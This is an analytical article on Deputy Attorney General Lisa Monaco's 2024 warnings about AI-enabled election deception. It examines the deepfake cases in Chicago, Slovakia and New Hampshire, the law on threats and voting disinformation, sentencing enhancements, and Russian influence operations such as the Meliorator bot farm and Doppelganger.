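# Lisa Monaco on AI, Deepfakes and Threats to the 2024 US Elections

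## What Monaco warned of, and why she thought existing law could meet it

Lisa Monaco is an American lawyer who served as Deputy Attorney General of the United States from 2021 to 2025 and then joined Microsoft, according to *Lisa Monaco*, a biographical page from the Aspen Security Forum. The Deputy Attorney General is the second-ranking official in the US Justice Department and runs it day to day, in Monaco's case under Attorney General Merrick Garland. The department has more than 115,000 employees, includes the FBI, prosecutes federal crimes and represents the government in court. During the 2024 election year, Monaco repeatedly warned in speeches that artificial intelligence would help people deceive voters, and she argued that prosecutors already had many of the legal tools they needed.

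Monaco worried most about deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. In voice cloning, the audio version, software learns from a sample of speech how a person sounds and can then produce new sentences in an imitation of that voice. By early 2023 this took little skill. Kahn (2023), in *Advanced A.I. like ChatGPT, DALL-E, and voice-cloning tech*, reported that ElevenLabs had released software that needed a sample only a few seconds long. Good fake video was harder to make, and Chris Meserole, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Kahn that audio worried him more. A clip supposedly of a candidate saying something scandalous in a private meeting might surface at a key moment, and even if those present denied it, nobody else could know for sure whether it was real.

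In *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks at the University of Oxford*, a February 2024 speech, Monaco described a career spent mostly in the Justice Department. She joined straight from law school to work for Attorney General Janet Reno, and later prosecuted federal cases in Washington. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, she worked at the FBI, where she helped shift its focus from investigating crimes to preventing the next attack. She then headed the department's National Security Division as cyber threats grew.

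Two habits from that work appear in what Monaco said about AI. First, she thought about disrupting a threat by whatever means the government had, including but not limited to prosecution. She called this "all tools" in September 2024 at an event held by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Second, she expected to absorb a new technology into existing work, as the department had done by "incorporating cyber into every category of our work".

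### The Oxford speech

Monaco told her Oxford audience that every new technology is a "double-edged sword" and that AI "may be the sharpest blade yet". The Justice Department was already using it to trace the source of opioids, to sort the more than one million tips the public sends the FBI each year, and to digest evidence in very large cases, including those over the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Among the dangers she listed were biased decisions, child sexual abuse material and easier hacking. She was "particularly focused" on the risk to elections, because more than four billion people would have the chance to vote in 2024.

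She named three ways in which foreign adversaries and others could use AI against voters:

- They could inflame people, by filling social media with incendiary AI-generated content that feeds harassment and hate.
- They could impersonate sources that voters trust, using deepfakes that are "easy to create, and often hard to rapidly detect".
- They could spread falsehoods about elections through chatbots, fake images and cloned voices, and so deny people their say as voters.

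In the BBC interview *US worry about AI inciting violence and sowing chaos*, Monaco said the government worried about people using AI to incite violence.

Monaco cited the misuse of AI in elections "from Chicago and New Hampshire to Slovakia" as evidence that the danger had already arrived. In the New Hampshire case, an automated phone call imitated President Biden's voice.

On 27 February 2023, the day before Chicago's mayoral election, a Twitter account called Chicago Lakefront News posted a picture of the candidate Paul Vallas with a fake recording of his voice. The voice said that in his day a policeman could kill 17 or 18 people and "nobody would bat an eye", and called for "refunding the police". CBS News' *Vallas campaign condemns deepfake video posted to Twitter* reported that thousands of people saw the post before it disappeared. Twitter suspended the account, which was only days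 old. Some listeners apparently believed the recording, but Vallas still reached the runoff, which he lost to Brandon Johnson five weeks later. Kahn wrote that observers did not think the fake had much influence on the race. The episode is evidence only that somebody with no known resources could make a passable imitation of a candidate and put it before voters the day before an election.

The Slovak case was more serious. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, a video began to circulate with a still image of Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper Denník N. The soundtrack was a fake conversation in which the two discussed rigging the vote. The imitation Šimečka described buying votes in Roma villages, according to the International Press Institute's *Fake voices of Europe*.

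Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reconstructed how the video spread. Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, posted it on his public Telegram channel at 12:05 on 28 September. He had forwarded it from a hidden account, and it could not be traced further back. At about three in the afternoon Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook, where most of its audience saw it. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP started work at 3:45 and published their finding shortly before ten that night. Monaco therefore had good grounds for saying that deepfakes are hard to detect rapidly. The Slovak video was so crude that its makers had added subtitles, yet professionals, helped by outside experts, still took about six hours to expose it. The timing made matters worse, because Slovakia bans media discussion of the campaign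 in the last two days before a vote.

Šimečka's party led in exit polls but lost to the party of Robert Fico, who wanted to end military aid to Ukraine. Commentators then asked whether this was the first election that deepfakes had swung. In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argued that this explanation was too simple. They thought the exit polls probably understated Fico's support because his distrustful voters were less willing to talk to pollsters. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, over half already believed stories about election manipulation, and pro-Kremlin outlets had been active in the country for more than a decade. De Nadal and Jančárik still took the recording seriously, because private messaging channels hide how far such a clip spreads and prominent politicians had shared this one as genuine.

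De Nadal and Jančárik make the stronger argument, though nobody has measured how many votes the recording changed. AFP's fact-checker put its views at a little over 100,000, in a country with about 3.5 million Facebook users. That is a large audience for one fake, but many of those who saw it probably already believed that elections were rigged. Monaco said at Oxford that she feared the three fakes were "just the start", but she did not claim that any of them had changed a result.

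### The law of the horse

Monaco took her legal argument from Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge and University of Chicago professor. In 1996, when some lawyers wanted a separate body of law for the internet, Easterbrook compared the idea to a "Law of the Horse". Courts decide many cases about horses, but ordinary sales law covers a bad sale and ordinary injury law covers a kick, so it would be a mistake to group the cases together because they all involve a horse. Monaco thought the department had followed this advice with cyber crime and should do the same with AI. "Identity theft using AI is still identity theft," she said, and she made the same point about discrimination and price fixing. Where AI made an offence significantly more dangerous, prosecutors would ask for a longer sentence.

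Monaco called existing laws a "firm foundation", but said that the law on AI would develop and that the department would build on its tools "where new ones may be needed". The Federal Communications Commission made AI-generated voice calls illegal that same month, as Barrón-López and Popat reported in *How AI-generated misinformation threatens election integrity*. This supported her view of existing law, because the commission applied a law already in place on robocalls and did not need Congress to pass a new one.

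The argument is sound but close to true by definition, because an act that is already a crime remains one when done with AI. It gives prosecutors no basis for charging someone over an otherwise lawful act, and a good deal of election deception is lawful in the United States.

The case that Monaco held up as a model illustrates the difficulty. On 7 May 2024, at the RSA Conference, a cybersecurity gathering in San Francisco, she said "we're not starting from scratch" and pointed to the department's action against an online influencer who had spread false claims about voting by text message. She said the case had not involved AI, but that AI could "supercharge exactly that type of scheme", as Rascon (2024) reported for the trade outlet MeriTalk. Rascon does not name the influencer, but the description fits Douglass Mackey, who in November 2016 posted images on Twitter telling supporters of Hillary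 Clinton that they could vote by texting "Hillary" to a five-digit number. A jury had convicted Mackey under section 241 of the federal criminal code, which makes it a crime for two or more people to conspire to injure someone in the exercise of a legal right.

Mackey's appeal was pending when Monaco spoke. In July 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit threw out his conviction in *United States v. Mackey* (2025). Prosecutors had relied on private Twitter groups whose members swapped ideas for fake voting notices, but they had not proved that Mackey saw those exchanges, let alone agreed to anything. Both sides accepted that posting the images on his own would not have been a crime under section 241, and the court added that this would be true even if he had meant to deprive people of their votes.

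This matters more for AI than it did for Mackey's memes, because cloned voices and generated images let one person do what used to take a team, and a law that requires a conspiracy does not reach someone acting alone. Prosecutors can still try to use section 241 against false voting instructions where they can prove an agreement, since the judges assumed, without deciding, that the section covers them. The laws on robocalls and voter intimidation may also reach some people who act alone. But Monaco's best precedent for the third harm on her Oxford list turned out to be much weaker than she had suggested.

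Federal criminal law covers fakes about candidates even less. The Vallas recording gave no false information about how to vote. An expert interviewed by CBS News agreed that it could count as defamation, which would let Vallas sue its maker if he could identify them. Federal campaign law would not have helped him because it governs only races for federal office, and it has large gaps even there. It forbids "fraudulent misrepresentation", and the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission to apply that ban to deceptive deepfakes. Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads* (2023) reported that the commissioners split 3–3 in June 2023, so the request did not advance. Craig Holman of Public Citizen conceded in Truthout's *FEC faces calls to regulate deceptive AI in campaign ads* that some AI-generated political ads fall outside the commission's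 authority. Campaign ads must state who is behind them, but the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* notes that they need not disclose AI-generated content.

An American acting alone and unpaid who clones a presidential candidate's voice, makes it say something vile and posts the result has probably committed no federal crime. Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's president, concluded from the deadlock that Congress and the states should outlaw deceptive deepfakes themselves. According to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*, one bill introduced in Congress, the NO FAKES Act, would give people a right over their own voice and likeness and penalise unauthorised AI imitations, though its House sponsors did not expect it to pass that year. In *The Federal and State Legislative Landscape on the Use of AI in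 Elections*, Kuckuk (2025) told Vermont legislators about another bill, which would require political ads to disclose substantial AI-generated content.

Any such law must comply with the First Amendment, which protects a great deal of false political speech. De Nadal and Jančárik also warn that governments elsewhere have used misinformation laws to weaken independent journalism. The gap in Mackey's case is the easiest to justify closing, with a law that bans anyone, even someone acting alone, from knowingly spreading false information about when, where or how to vote. That law would not need to mention AI, so Easterbrook's point holds up better than Monaco's confidence in existing law.

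### From Oxford to the last weeks of the campaign

Monaco largely repeated her Oxford message at the RSA Conference. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Readout of Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco's Trip to California* (2024) again refers to the "firm foundation" of existing law. Her tone was sharper by 2 August, when she told lawyers in Chicago that the misuse of AI was "perhaps the most disruptive and novel threat to our democratic process" (Monaco, 2024, *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks at the 2024 American Bar Association*). She said AI could embolden people who threaten election workers, help wrongdoers hide their identity, give them new ways to misinform and threaten voters through altered video or cloned audio, and help them recruit and radicalise others.

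The last two come from the Oxford list. The first two added election workers and anonymity, and they connected AI more closely to the department's ordinary criminal work, because a threat of violence is a crime whether a person or an AI writes it. Monaco's examples of enforcement were a court filing about AI-generated robocalls and the disruption of a Russian bot farm, which used software to run fake social media accounts. Most of the speech, though, was about foreign governments and violent threats in general, which she described AI as "supercharging".

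A month later, Monaco prepared remarks for the Election Threats Task Force's meeting of 4 September. *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks at the Convening…* covers threats to election workers and Russian and Iranian influence operations but does not mention AI. Not much can be read into the omission, because the remarks were short, Garland had just laid out that day's actions against Russia, and Monaco may have departed from the script.

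On 26 September Monaco told the Atlantic Council that the threats to the election were more complex and diverse than any she had seen, "all of it fueled by and accelerated by artificial intelligence". She said Russian actors were using AI-generated content to target particular groups of voters, and Iran was spreading such content through networks of fake personas. This was her broadest claim of the year, but she did not say how much AI had added to operations that Russia and Iran would have run anyway. She repeated that "the law applies", this time about companies that misuse AI. She ended by saying that she had "a great deal of confidence" in the vote itself, because state and local officials run American elections through a system too dispersed to be easy to subvert.

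Monaco left office in January 2025 and became Microsoft's president of global affairs later that year. In September 2025 President Trump demanded that the company fire her, calling her "a menace to U.S. national security" (Smith, 2025, *Meet Lisa Monaco, the 57-year-old Microsoft executive Trump wants fired*). She still held the job a year later, when she discussed AI and cyberattacks in GZERO Media's *How can AI help defend against cyberattacks?* (2026). She has kept some of her earlier language. At the 2025 Paris Peace Forum she spoke of adversaries acting at a speed and scale "often fueled by AI" (GZERO Media, 2025), but her subject was ransomware and attacks on hospitals. She appears to have made no notable public statement about AI and elections since leaving the department.

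## Threats to election workers and false calls to voters

Monaco had overseen the department's response to threats against election workers for almost three years before she brought AI into it. After the 2020 presidential election, people who wrongly believed fraud had decided the result began threatening the officials and volunteers who had run it. In June 2021 Garland announced an Election Threats Task Force and Monaco launched it. The Justice Department described her at the time as its organiser and leader, but the Public Integrity Section, a unit of specialists in corruption and election crime, ran its cases. By 2024 John Keller led the task force, and Garland thanked him in *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks*.

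An election worker who received a threat could phone the FBI or file a complaint on its tips website. The task force reviewed the complaint and decided whether to refer it for investigation. If it did, agents from an FBI field office investigated with federal prosecutors from the local US attorney's office. According to the Justice Department's *Election Threats* page, the task force also drew on specialists in computer crime, civil rights and national security, and on the Postal Inspection Service and the Department of Homeland Security.

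Few reports led to prosecution. The task force looked into thousands of messages and acts, according to Route Fifty's *Democrats push Justice Department to keep Election Threats Task Force amid rollbacks* (2025). By May 2024 it had brought 17 prosecutions and won 13 convictions, according to Axios' *DOJ*. This is partly because the First Amendment protects a lot of vicious speech. Prosecutors can charge only a "true threat", meaning a serious expression of an intent to commit violence.

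The number of prosecutions is therefore a poor guide to what election workers experienced. A better guide is a February and March 2024 survey by the Brennan Center for Justice, a nonprofit. Of the more than 900 local election officials surveyed, 38% reported threats, harassment or abuse, Lyngaas writes in *Justice Department to seek tougher sentences for AI-fueled election crimes*. That figure includes lawful insults as well as crimes, so it doesn't measure the crime rate either. But more than a third of the officials knew somebody who had resigned at least partly over safety, up from 22% a year earlier.

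### Longer sentences for using AI

In her Oxford speech, Monaco argued that AI, like a gun, can make a crime more dangerous. American courts punish crimes committed with guns more severely for this reason. She said the department would try to change the existing sentencing rules if they proved inadequate.

On 13 May 2024, Monaco told a meeting of the task force that "violent threats using AI are still violent threats". She said prosecutors would seek longer sentences for crimes, including threats and voter suppression, that AI made "more dangerous and more impactful". She also said that people who threatened election workers were already using technology to hide their identities, and that AI was the most disruptive of the technologies involved.

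The comparison with guns works better as a principle than as a description of the law. Congress has set mandatory extra prison time for using a gun in a violent crime, but prosecutors had no equivalent for AI and had to use rules written for other purposes. A department spokesperson told Axios that these were the sentencing enhancements for "sophisticated means" and "special skill" and, where neither applied, an upward variance, which is a sentence above the recommended range.

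The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) gives each federal offence a base level, which goes up or down when particular facts are present. A table then converts the final level and the offender's criminal record into a range of months in prison. The judge has to calculate this range but can impose a sentence outside it.

For a first offender whom a jury convicts of making one threat, with no other aggravating factors, the offense level is 12 and the table recommends 10 to 16 months in prison. A special skill adds two levels, and the range at level 14 is 15 to 21 months. Using AI would therefore add about five months to the recommended sentence.

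Threats against officials usually start higher than this. In *United States v. Mitchell*, a case about threatening phone calls after the 2000 election, the court began at level 12 and added three levels under the rule on official victims. That rule now adds six levels in threat cases. A first offender who threatens a county election official because of the official's job might well begin at level 18, with a sentencing range of 27 to 33 months. The special-skill increase would raise that range to 33 to 41 months. A guilty plea lowers all of these figures.

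It is doubtful that the increase would apply. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2013) defines a special skill as one that the general public lacks and that usually takes "substantial education, training or licensing". Its examples include pilots, doctors and demolition experts. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (2017) asks whether an "average person off the street" has the skill. The Third Circuit has held that formal education is not essential, so a self-taught programmer who built a voice-cloning system might qualify, but someone who uploads a few seconds of audio to a consumer website and types a sentence almost certainly would not.

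Monaco was worried about AI because it made election crimes "easier to hide and cheaper to perpetrate". But the special-skill rule punishes people for having a rare ability, so it fits her policy less well as the software becomes easier to use.

A more basic problem is that the "sophisticated means" enhancement does not seem to cover threats. It appears only in the guidelines for certain crimes, such as fraud. The guideline for threats has its own list of increases, none of which is for sophistication, and the list has changed little since the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2007 Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2007). A sentence goes up if, for example, the offender showed an intent to carry out the threat, made more than two threats, violated a court protection order or seriously disrupted a public service.

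The U.S. Sentencing Commission considered turning sophisticated means into a general adjustment, which could then have applied to threats. It included this option in *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2025), a notice published almost a year after Monaco left office. The commissioners left the change out of the amendments they adopted in April 2026, according to Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*.

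The remaining option is an upward variance, a sentence above the guidelines range. A judge who thinks a cloned voice made a threat more frightening can impose one, but judges could already do this before May 2024. So the policy mostly set what prosecutors should ask for. It may have deterred someone, but there is no evidence either way.

### The cases the task force brought

By October 2024 the department had published a list of 20 cases involving threats to what it called the election community. The summaries, none of which mentions AI, describe voicemails, emails, texts, online posts and a few physical attacks. Quintez Brown pleaded guilty to trying to kill a candidate for mayor of Louisville by shooting at him in his campaign office. Prosecutors accused Solomon Peña and others of a shooting spree at the homes of elected officials in New Mexico. Eight of the 20 cases involve threats against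 election officials in Arizona, most of them in Maricopa County.

Of the 12 people sentenced by then, nine received between 14 months and three and a half years in prison. The lightest sentences were 30 days in jail, home detention and two years' probation. The list also omits one defendant whom a jury acquitted.

The summaries are only a sentence or two long and could have left out a use of AI, but this seems unlikely because the department was publicly looking for such cases and had good reason to publicise one. A better defence of Monaco's warning is that she was talking about future threats, while several of these crimes followed the 2020 election, before cheap voice cloning existed. Even so, the list suggests that people who wanted to frighten an election worker did not need AI, because they could use a phone and were often angry enough to leave a message in their own voice.

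Since then, no federal judge appears to have given a longer sentence in an election case because of AI. The most obvious case for such a sentence was the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, which led to a state trial, a federal fine and a private lawsuit, but no federal prosecution.

### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters received a call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. It dismissed Republican efforts to draw Democrats into their primary as "a bunch of malarkey", a favourite phrase of Biden's. It then told people to "save your vote for the November election" and said that voting on Tuesday would only help Donald Trump. This was false, since people who vote in a primary can still vote in November.

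Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted he was behind the call. He paid Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, $150 to make the recording. The rest of this account comes from the plaintiffs' complaint, as summarised in the Justice Department's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2024). Kramer gave Voice Broadcasting a script and a list of voters, and told the company to make the calls appear to come from Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Voice Broadcasting placed 9,851 calls using equipment from a related defendant, Life Corporation. Lingo Telecom, a phone company, carried 3,978 of them and vouched that Life Corporation was entitled to use Sullivan's number. The League of Women Voters, which sued over the calls, said they took 36 hours from idea to delivery.

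Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Biden for the nomination, but the Phillips campaign denied any part in the scheme. Kramer said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. He testified that he remembered thinking, "This is going to be my one good deed this year" (quoted in Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

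The league and three voters sued Kramer and the companies in March 2024. They relied mainly on section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which forbids anyone to "intimidate, threaten, or coerce" a person for voting or trying to vote. Lingo replied that the call was at most deceptive, and that deceiving voters is different from intimidating them.

The Justice Department entered the case on 25 July with a statement of interest, a brief in which the government explains its view of the law without becoming a party. It took no position on the disputed facts. It argued that private citizens can sue under section 11(b), and that a deceptive message breaks the law if it would intimidate a reasonable voter who knew the context. The plaintiffs would not have to prove that Kramer meant to intimidate anyone, or that anyone stayed at home as a result. The department suggested that a court look at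 several things:

- whether the call warned of bad consequences, which might include losing the right to vote
- whether it borrowed the credibility of a familiar figure, such as the president
- whether it came too close to the election for anyone to correct it
- whether it singled out a particular group, and what that group had been through before

Voice cloning matters mainly when a call imitates a familiar figure. The brief illustrates Monaco's approach well because it applied a 1965 law to AI.

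It was also a stretch on the facts. The department's closest precedent was a 2020 robocall that a federal court in New York had found unlawful. That call led listeners to fear arrest, debt collection and compulsory vaccination if they voted by mail. The fake Biden call contained no threats. The worst consequence it implied was that people who voted on Tuesday would be unable to vote in November, and many listeners would have taken it as just bad advice.

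The argument never went to trial. The judge refused to dismiss the case but also denied a preliminary injunction, finding that the plaintiffs faced no irreparable harm and had not been specific enough about what they wanted, according to the League of Women Voters. Both sides agreed to dismiss Lingo from the case in March 2025, and the other two companies settled in May. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025), those two companies acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters". They agreed to require a signed statement for each number a client wants to display, have an employee listen to every recording before it goes out, and drop any client who breaks the rules.

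Kramer never appeared in the civil case. Later in 2025 the court entered a default judgment against him on all four claims, awarded damages to the three voters and permanently banned him from running such calls anywhere in the country. The league called this a critical precedent. The judgment helps the plaintiffs, but it is weak support for later cases because nobody argued the other side.

New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. The Democratic National Committee had moved the state from its traditional early place in the primary calendar, so Biden had not put his name on the ballot, though he won on write-in votes. Kramer's lawyers argued that the primary was therefore a meaningless straw poll to which the suppression law did not apply. They also argued that Kramer could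 not have impersonated a candidate, because Biden was not a declared one and the recording never gave his name. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer on every count, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

The acquittal is a poor guide to how a jury would treat a cloned voice elsewhere, because jurors do not give reasons and the defence would be hard to repeat in an ordinary election. The Federal Communications Commission had fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the source of the calls, and he told the Associated Press that he would not pay. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million. The companies that carried the call paid money or changed how they work, while Kramer, who admitted commissioning it, avoided prison. Pressure on phone companies may be the more promising approach, since they can stop a call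 before voters hear it.

### False voting information after the Mackey appeal

The department's published guidance on AI and elections was more cautious than Monaco's speeches. The department wrote that using generative AI "is not inherently criminal" and that the First Amendment generally protects it, as it does other forms of expression. It listed three kinds of conduct that the amendment does not protect: threats, fraud, and disinformation about the time, place or manner of voting that deprives people of their vote. It said prosecutors would treat AI as an aggravating factor in suitable cases.

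The law on voting disinformation is much less settled than the well-established law on threats and fraud. The department's main attempt to establish it was the prosecution of Douglass Mackey over his fake vote-by-text images. A judge sentenced him to seven months in prison, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed his conviction. The court's reasoning shows how hard these cases are to prove, even when prosecutors have the suspects' private messages.

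Prosecutors had to tie Mackey to a private Twitter group called the War Room. The group received more than 600 messages a day, and only 12 of those in evidence concerned fake voting instructions. Mackey had posted nothing there for two weeks. He had taken his images from 4chan, a public message board, when similar ones were circulating widely. Another member, who pleaded guilty and testified for the government, described "kind of like a silent agreement" but did not claim to have ever met or spoken to Mackey. The judges thought it just as plausible that Mackey had acted alone.

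Prosecutors also had no evidence that his posts had kept anyone from voting. About 5,000 people texted the number in the images, but roughly 98% of them got an automatic reply saying the advertisement had nothing to do with the Clinton campaign. The campaign had spotted the images and contacted the company behind its text-messaging service. This helped voters more than the prosecution, which began four years later.

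Critics objected more broadly that convicting Mackey threatened free speech, whatever the evidence of a plot. The Harvard Law Review's *First Amendment Recent Case* called the precedent "a dangerous one" before the appeal court reversed the conviction. The judges did not settle the free speech question because they ruled on the evidence.

Kramer would have been difficult to prosecute under the same conspiracy law. He had a magician and several companies working for him, but hiring them was a conspiracy against voters only if they shared his aim. Section 11(b) does not require a conspiracy and, if the department's reading is right, also covers some deception. But its remedies are injunctions and damages, and longer sentences do not help against someone prosecutors cannot convict.

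### The task force after January 2025

The department also dealt informally with false voting information. Around each election, prosecutors and agents staffed a command centre at FBI headquarters. Pagliery (2026) reports in *2026 midterms poised to have less federal oversight* that they sometimes spotted people spreading lies online to keep a party's supporters or a region's voters from the polls. An FBI agent would then visit the person, in what was known as a "soft knock", to let them know the government had noticed. These visits rarely led to charges. They were much faster than a trial, though there is something uncomfortable about sending agents to the door of a person who may have broken no law.

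Most of this enforcement structure is gone. In September 2024, the Public Integrity Section was still growing, and Argentieri said in *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks* that it had five more attorneys for its election crimes work. The task force's future quickly became unclear after the change of administration. In March 2025, 31 Democratic senators wrote to the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, asking about its status and future resources. The department has since archived the task force's web page but does not seem to have announced a formal closure.

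The section that led the task force has lost most of its lawyers. The head of its Election Crimes Branch resigned, and the department had not replaced him by June 2026. It had also taken down its 281-page guide to prosecuting election offences, cancelled training for prosecutors and FBI agents, and suspended the rule requiring local prosecutors to consult the section before acting on suspected election crimes. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Cutting Back on State Election Safeguards* (2026) reported in April that the department's leaders had eliminated the command centre.

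A spokesperson told Pagliery that the department's priorities were now election integrity and protection against "voting fraud and civil rights violations". The department also said it had appointed an officer in every district to handle election-day complaints, including those about threats of violence. Election workers can still report threats, but local prosecutors, few of whom specialise in election crime, now make most of the decisions about how to respond.

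## Russian influence operations and how the department disrupted them

The people who run foreign propaganda usually live where American courts cannot reach them, so the Justice Department could seldom hope to put them on trial. But it could seize the web addresses they used and publish what it knew about them, as it did with two Russian operations in the summer of 2024. Monaco stressed the role of AI both times.

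### The RT bot farm

On 9 July 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm, which Monaco mentioned in her Chicago speech a few weeks later. A deputy editor-in-chief of RT, Russia's state broadcaster, had organised the bot farm's development in early 2022, when RT's leaders wanted new ways to reach people beyond television. In early 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's successor to the KGB, set up a "private intelligence organization" with the Kremlin's approval and money. Its members, who included RT employees, used the bots to spread the Russian government's messages.

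According to Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They've Unraveled A Russian Bot Network*, another US agency tipped off the FBI. X then gave agents the email addresses behind the suspect accounts, many of which used domains bought from an Arizona provider under a false name. Agents followed a series of recovery email addresses back to an account from 2015. The phone number on that account led to one of the RT employees.

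The FBI, a US military cyber unit, and Canadian and Dutch agencies described the software, called Meliorator, in *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024). Its control panel had two main tabs. One held "souls", or false identities. The operator picked a type of person, and the software filled in anything left blank, such as a location, political views and a short biography. The other held "thoughts", automated actions such as posting a video, liking a post or replying to someone, which the operator could assign to one soul or a group. Meliorator could also get past some of the checks that X used to catch automated accounts.

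The accounts came in three kinds. Some had full profiles, with an AI-generated photograph, a location and a hint of their politics, and they did most of the posting. Others had almost empty profiles and mainly liked other users' posts. The third kind, the most convincing, drew on data scraped from the web, and the FBI described these accounts as having "no AI-ties". They gathered followers and amplified disinformation from other accounts.

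AI therefore helped most with the faces, and even there its part may have been modest. The photographs and biographies came from Faker, a free program that developers mostly use to fill test databases with invented names and addresses. The FBI and its partners also wrote that Meliorator could tailor a message's topic and framing to each persona. That may well have involved AI, but their advisory contains no example of an AI-written post.

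The example posts that the department published date from October and November 2023, a year before the election, and concern Ukraine. A supposed resident of Minneapolis posted a video of Vladimir Putin describing parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania as gifts from Russia. Another bot, posing as a constituent, replied to a candidate for federal office with a video of Putin justifying the war. Monaco said that the department would not tolerate Russian agents "deploying AI to sow disinformation and fuel division among Americans". In these examples the propaganda was video of Putin himself speaking, and AI had at most helped to invent the person who posted it.

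The bots seem to have reached few people. Talking Points Memo found that the bot from Minneapolis had 23 followers, and the FBI gave no figures for the other accounts. CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm* noted that, according to both Meta and OpenAI, Russian propagandists who used AI were mostly failing to reach large audiences.

Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, was much more worried. In CSIS's *A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?*, she argued that Russia could now use AI to respond to a divisive event almost at once, writing messages and adapting them for different audiences, which used to take many people. She also pointed out that the bot farm had been in progress for two years before anyone stopped it. Her warning about what such software could do is reasonable, but none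 of the published posts shows the bots responding to events this way.

### Doppelganger

The second operation was much larger. On 4 September 2024 the department announced that it was seizing 32 domains that belonged to "Doppelganger", a set of Russian campaigns running since at least 2022. An FBI agent set out the evidence in the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024). Two Moscow companies, Social Design Agency (SDA) and Structura, ran one half of the operation, and the organisation ANO Dialog ran the other. All three worked under Sergei Kiriyenko, the first deputy chief of staff in Putin's office.

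SDA and Structura specialised in cybersquatting, which means registering a web address that imitates another organisation's. Readers who followed a link to washingtonpost.pm found the newspaper's logo and layout, and a real reporter's name and photograph above an article the reporter had not written. The other links on the page led to the real Washington Post. Typing in the bare address brought up only a blank page or an error message, which made the fake harder to find by accident. Readers arrived through advertisements or through links that fake American profiles posted in social media comments. ANO Dialog invented its own news outlets, including Election Watch and 50 States of Lie. The operation also used influencers, and SDA kept a list of more than 2,800 of them in 81 countries.

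The FBI had obtained SDA's internal plans. One, the "Good Old U.S.A. Project", proposed to reach voters in six swing states with "bogus stories disguised as newsworthy events". Another called for 200 Twitter accounts, four in each state, which would gain a million followers within a year. These were a contractor's proposals, so they are better evidence of what SDA wanted to do than of what it did. Stronger evidence of its activity comes from invoices it received for translating files whose names matched headlines on the fake Washington Post and Fox News sites.

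Monaco said in the Justice Department's announcement that the three organisations had used fake sites and profiles to "covertly promote AI-generated false narratives on social media". The agent's opening summary was narrower, and mentioned only that the operators had made their advertisements "in some cases" with AI tools. But there is more support for Monaco further into the Justice Department's affidavit:

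- Records from Meta pointed to AI-made images and videos in advertisements that attacked American politicians. The operators ran Facebook pages with names like CNN California.
- Records from OpenAI showed that people linked to Doppelganger had bought accounts for tools like ChatGPT, in order to write and edit articles and comments for its sites. They had registered with five email addresses, and one of these shared a device with 37 others, most of them named after Doppelganger's invented outlets.

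So Monaco's phrase was defensible, though it makes AI sound more central than it probably was. People chose the narratives. SDA's founder, Ilya Gambashidze, took notes at about 20 meetings of Putin's administration, where participants discussed themes and sometimes specific lies, such as a story about an American soldier raping a German woman. The agent did not estimate how many of the articles AI had written, and a translation bill from December 2023 suggests that SDA did not use a chatbot for all its language work. The operators were leasing imitation news domains by June 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI probably made an existing operation cheaper to run.

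### The RT funding case

On the same day, the department announced a case about a scheme that used money to reach other people's audiences. Michigan Public's *How Russian operatives covertly hired U.S. influencers to create viral videos* (2024) reported that prosecutors charged two RT employees, Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva, with conspiring to launder money and to violate the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government or organisation to register and disclose that work.

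According to the Justice Department's *Sealed Indictment*, RT secretly put nearly $10 million into a Tennessee company that published almost 2,000 videos, which received more than 16 million views on YouTube alone. Two commentators, with 2.4 million and 1.3 million subscribers, thought their backer was a wealthy financier named Eduard Grigoriann, who did not exist. One commentator wanted about $5 million a year and the other $100,000 for each weekly episode. A founder of the company warned that it would struggle to earn back these fees, but Grigoriann's supposed representative wanted to go ahead.

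The Cyber Post quoted Monaco as saying of this case that RT had "co-opted online commentators" to spread pro-Russian propaganda. The charges are unproven, and the views in the videos varied. Still, according to the published figures, this scheme reached far more Americans than the bot farm did, through real people whom viewers already followed.

### Seizing domains under sanctions and trademark law

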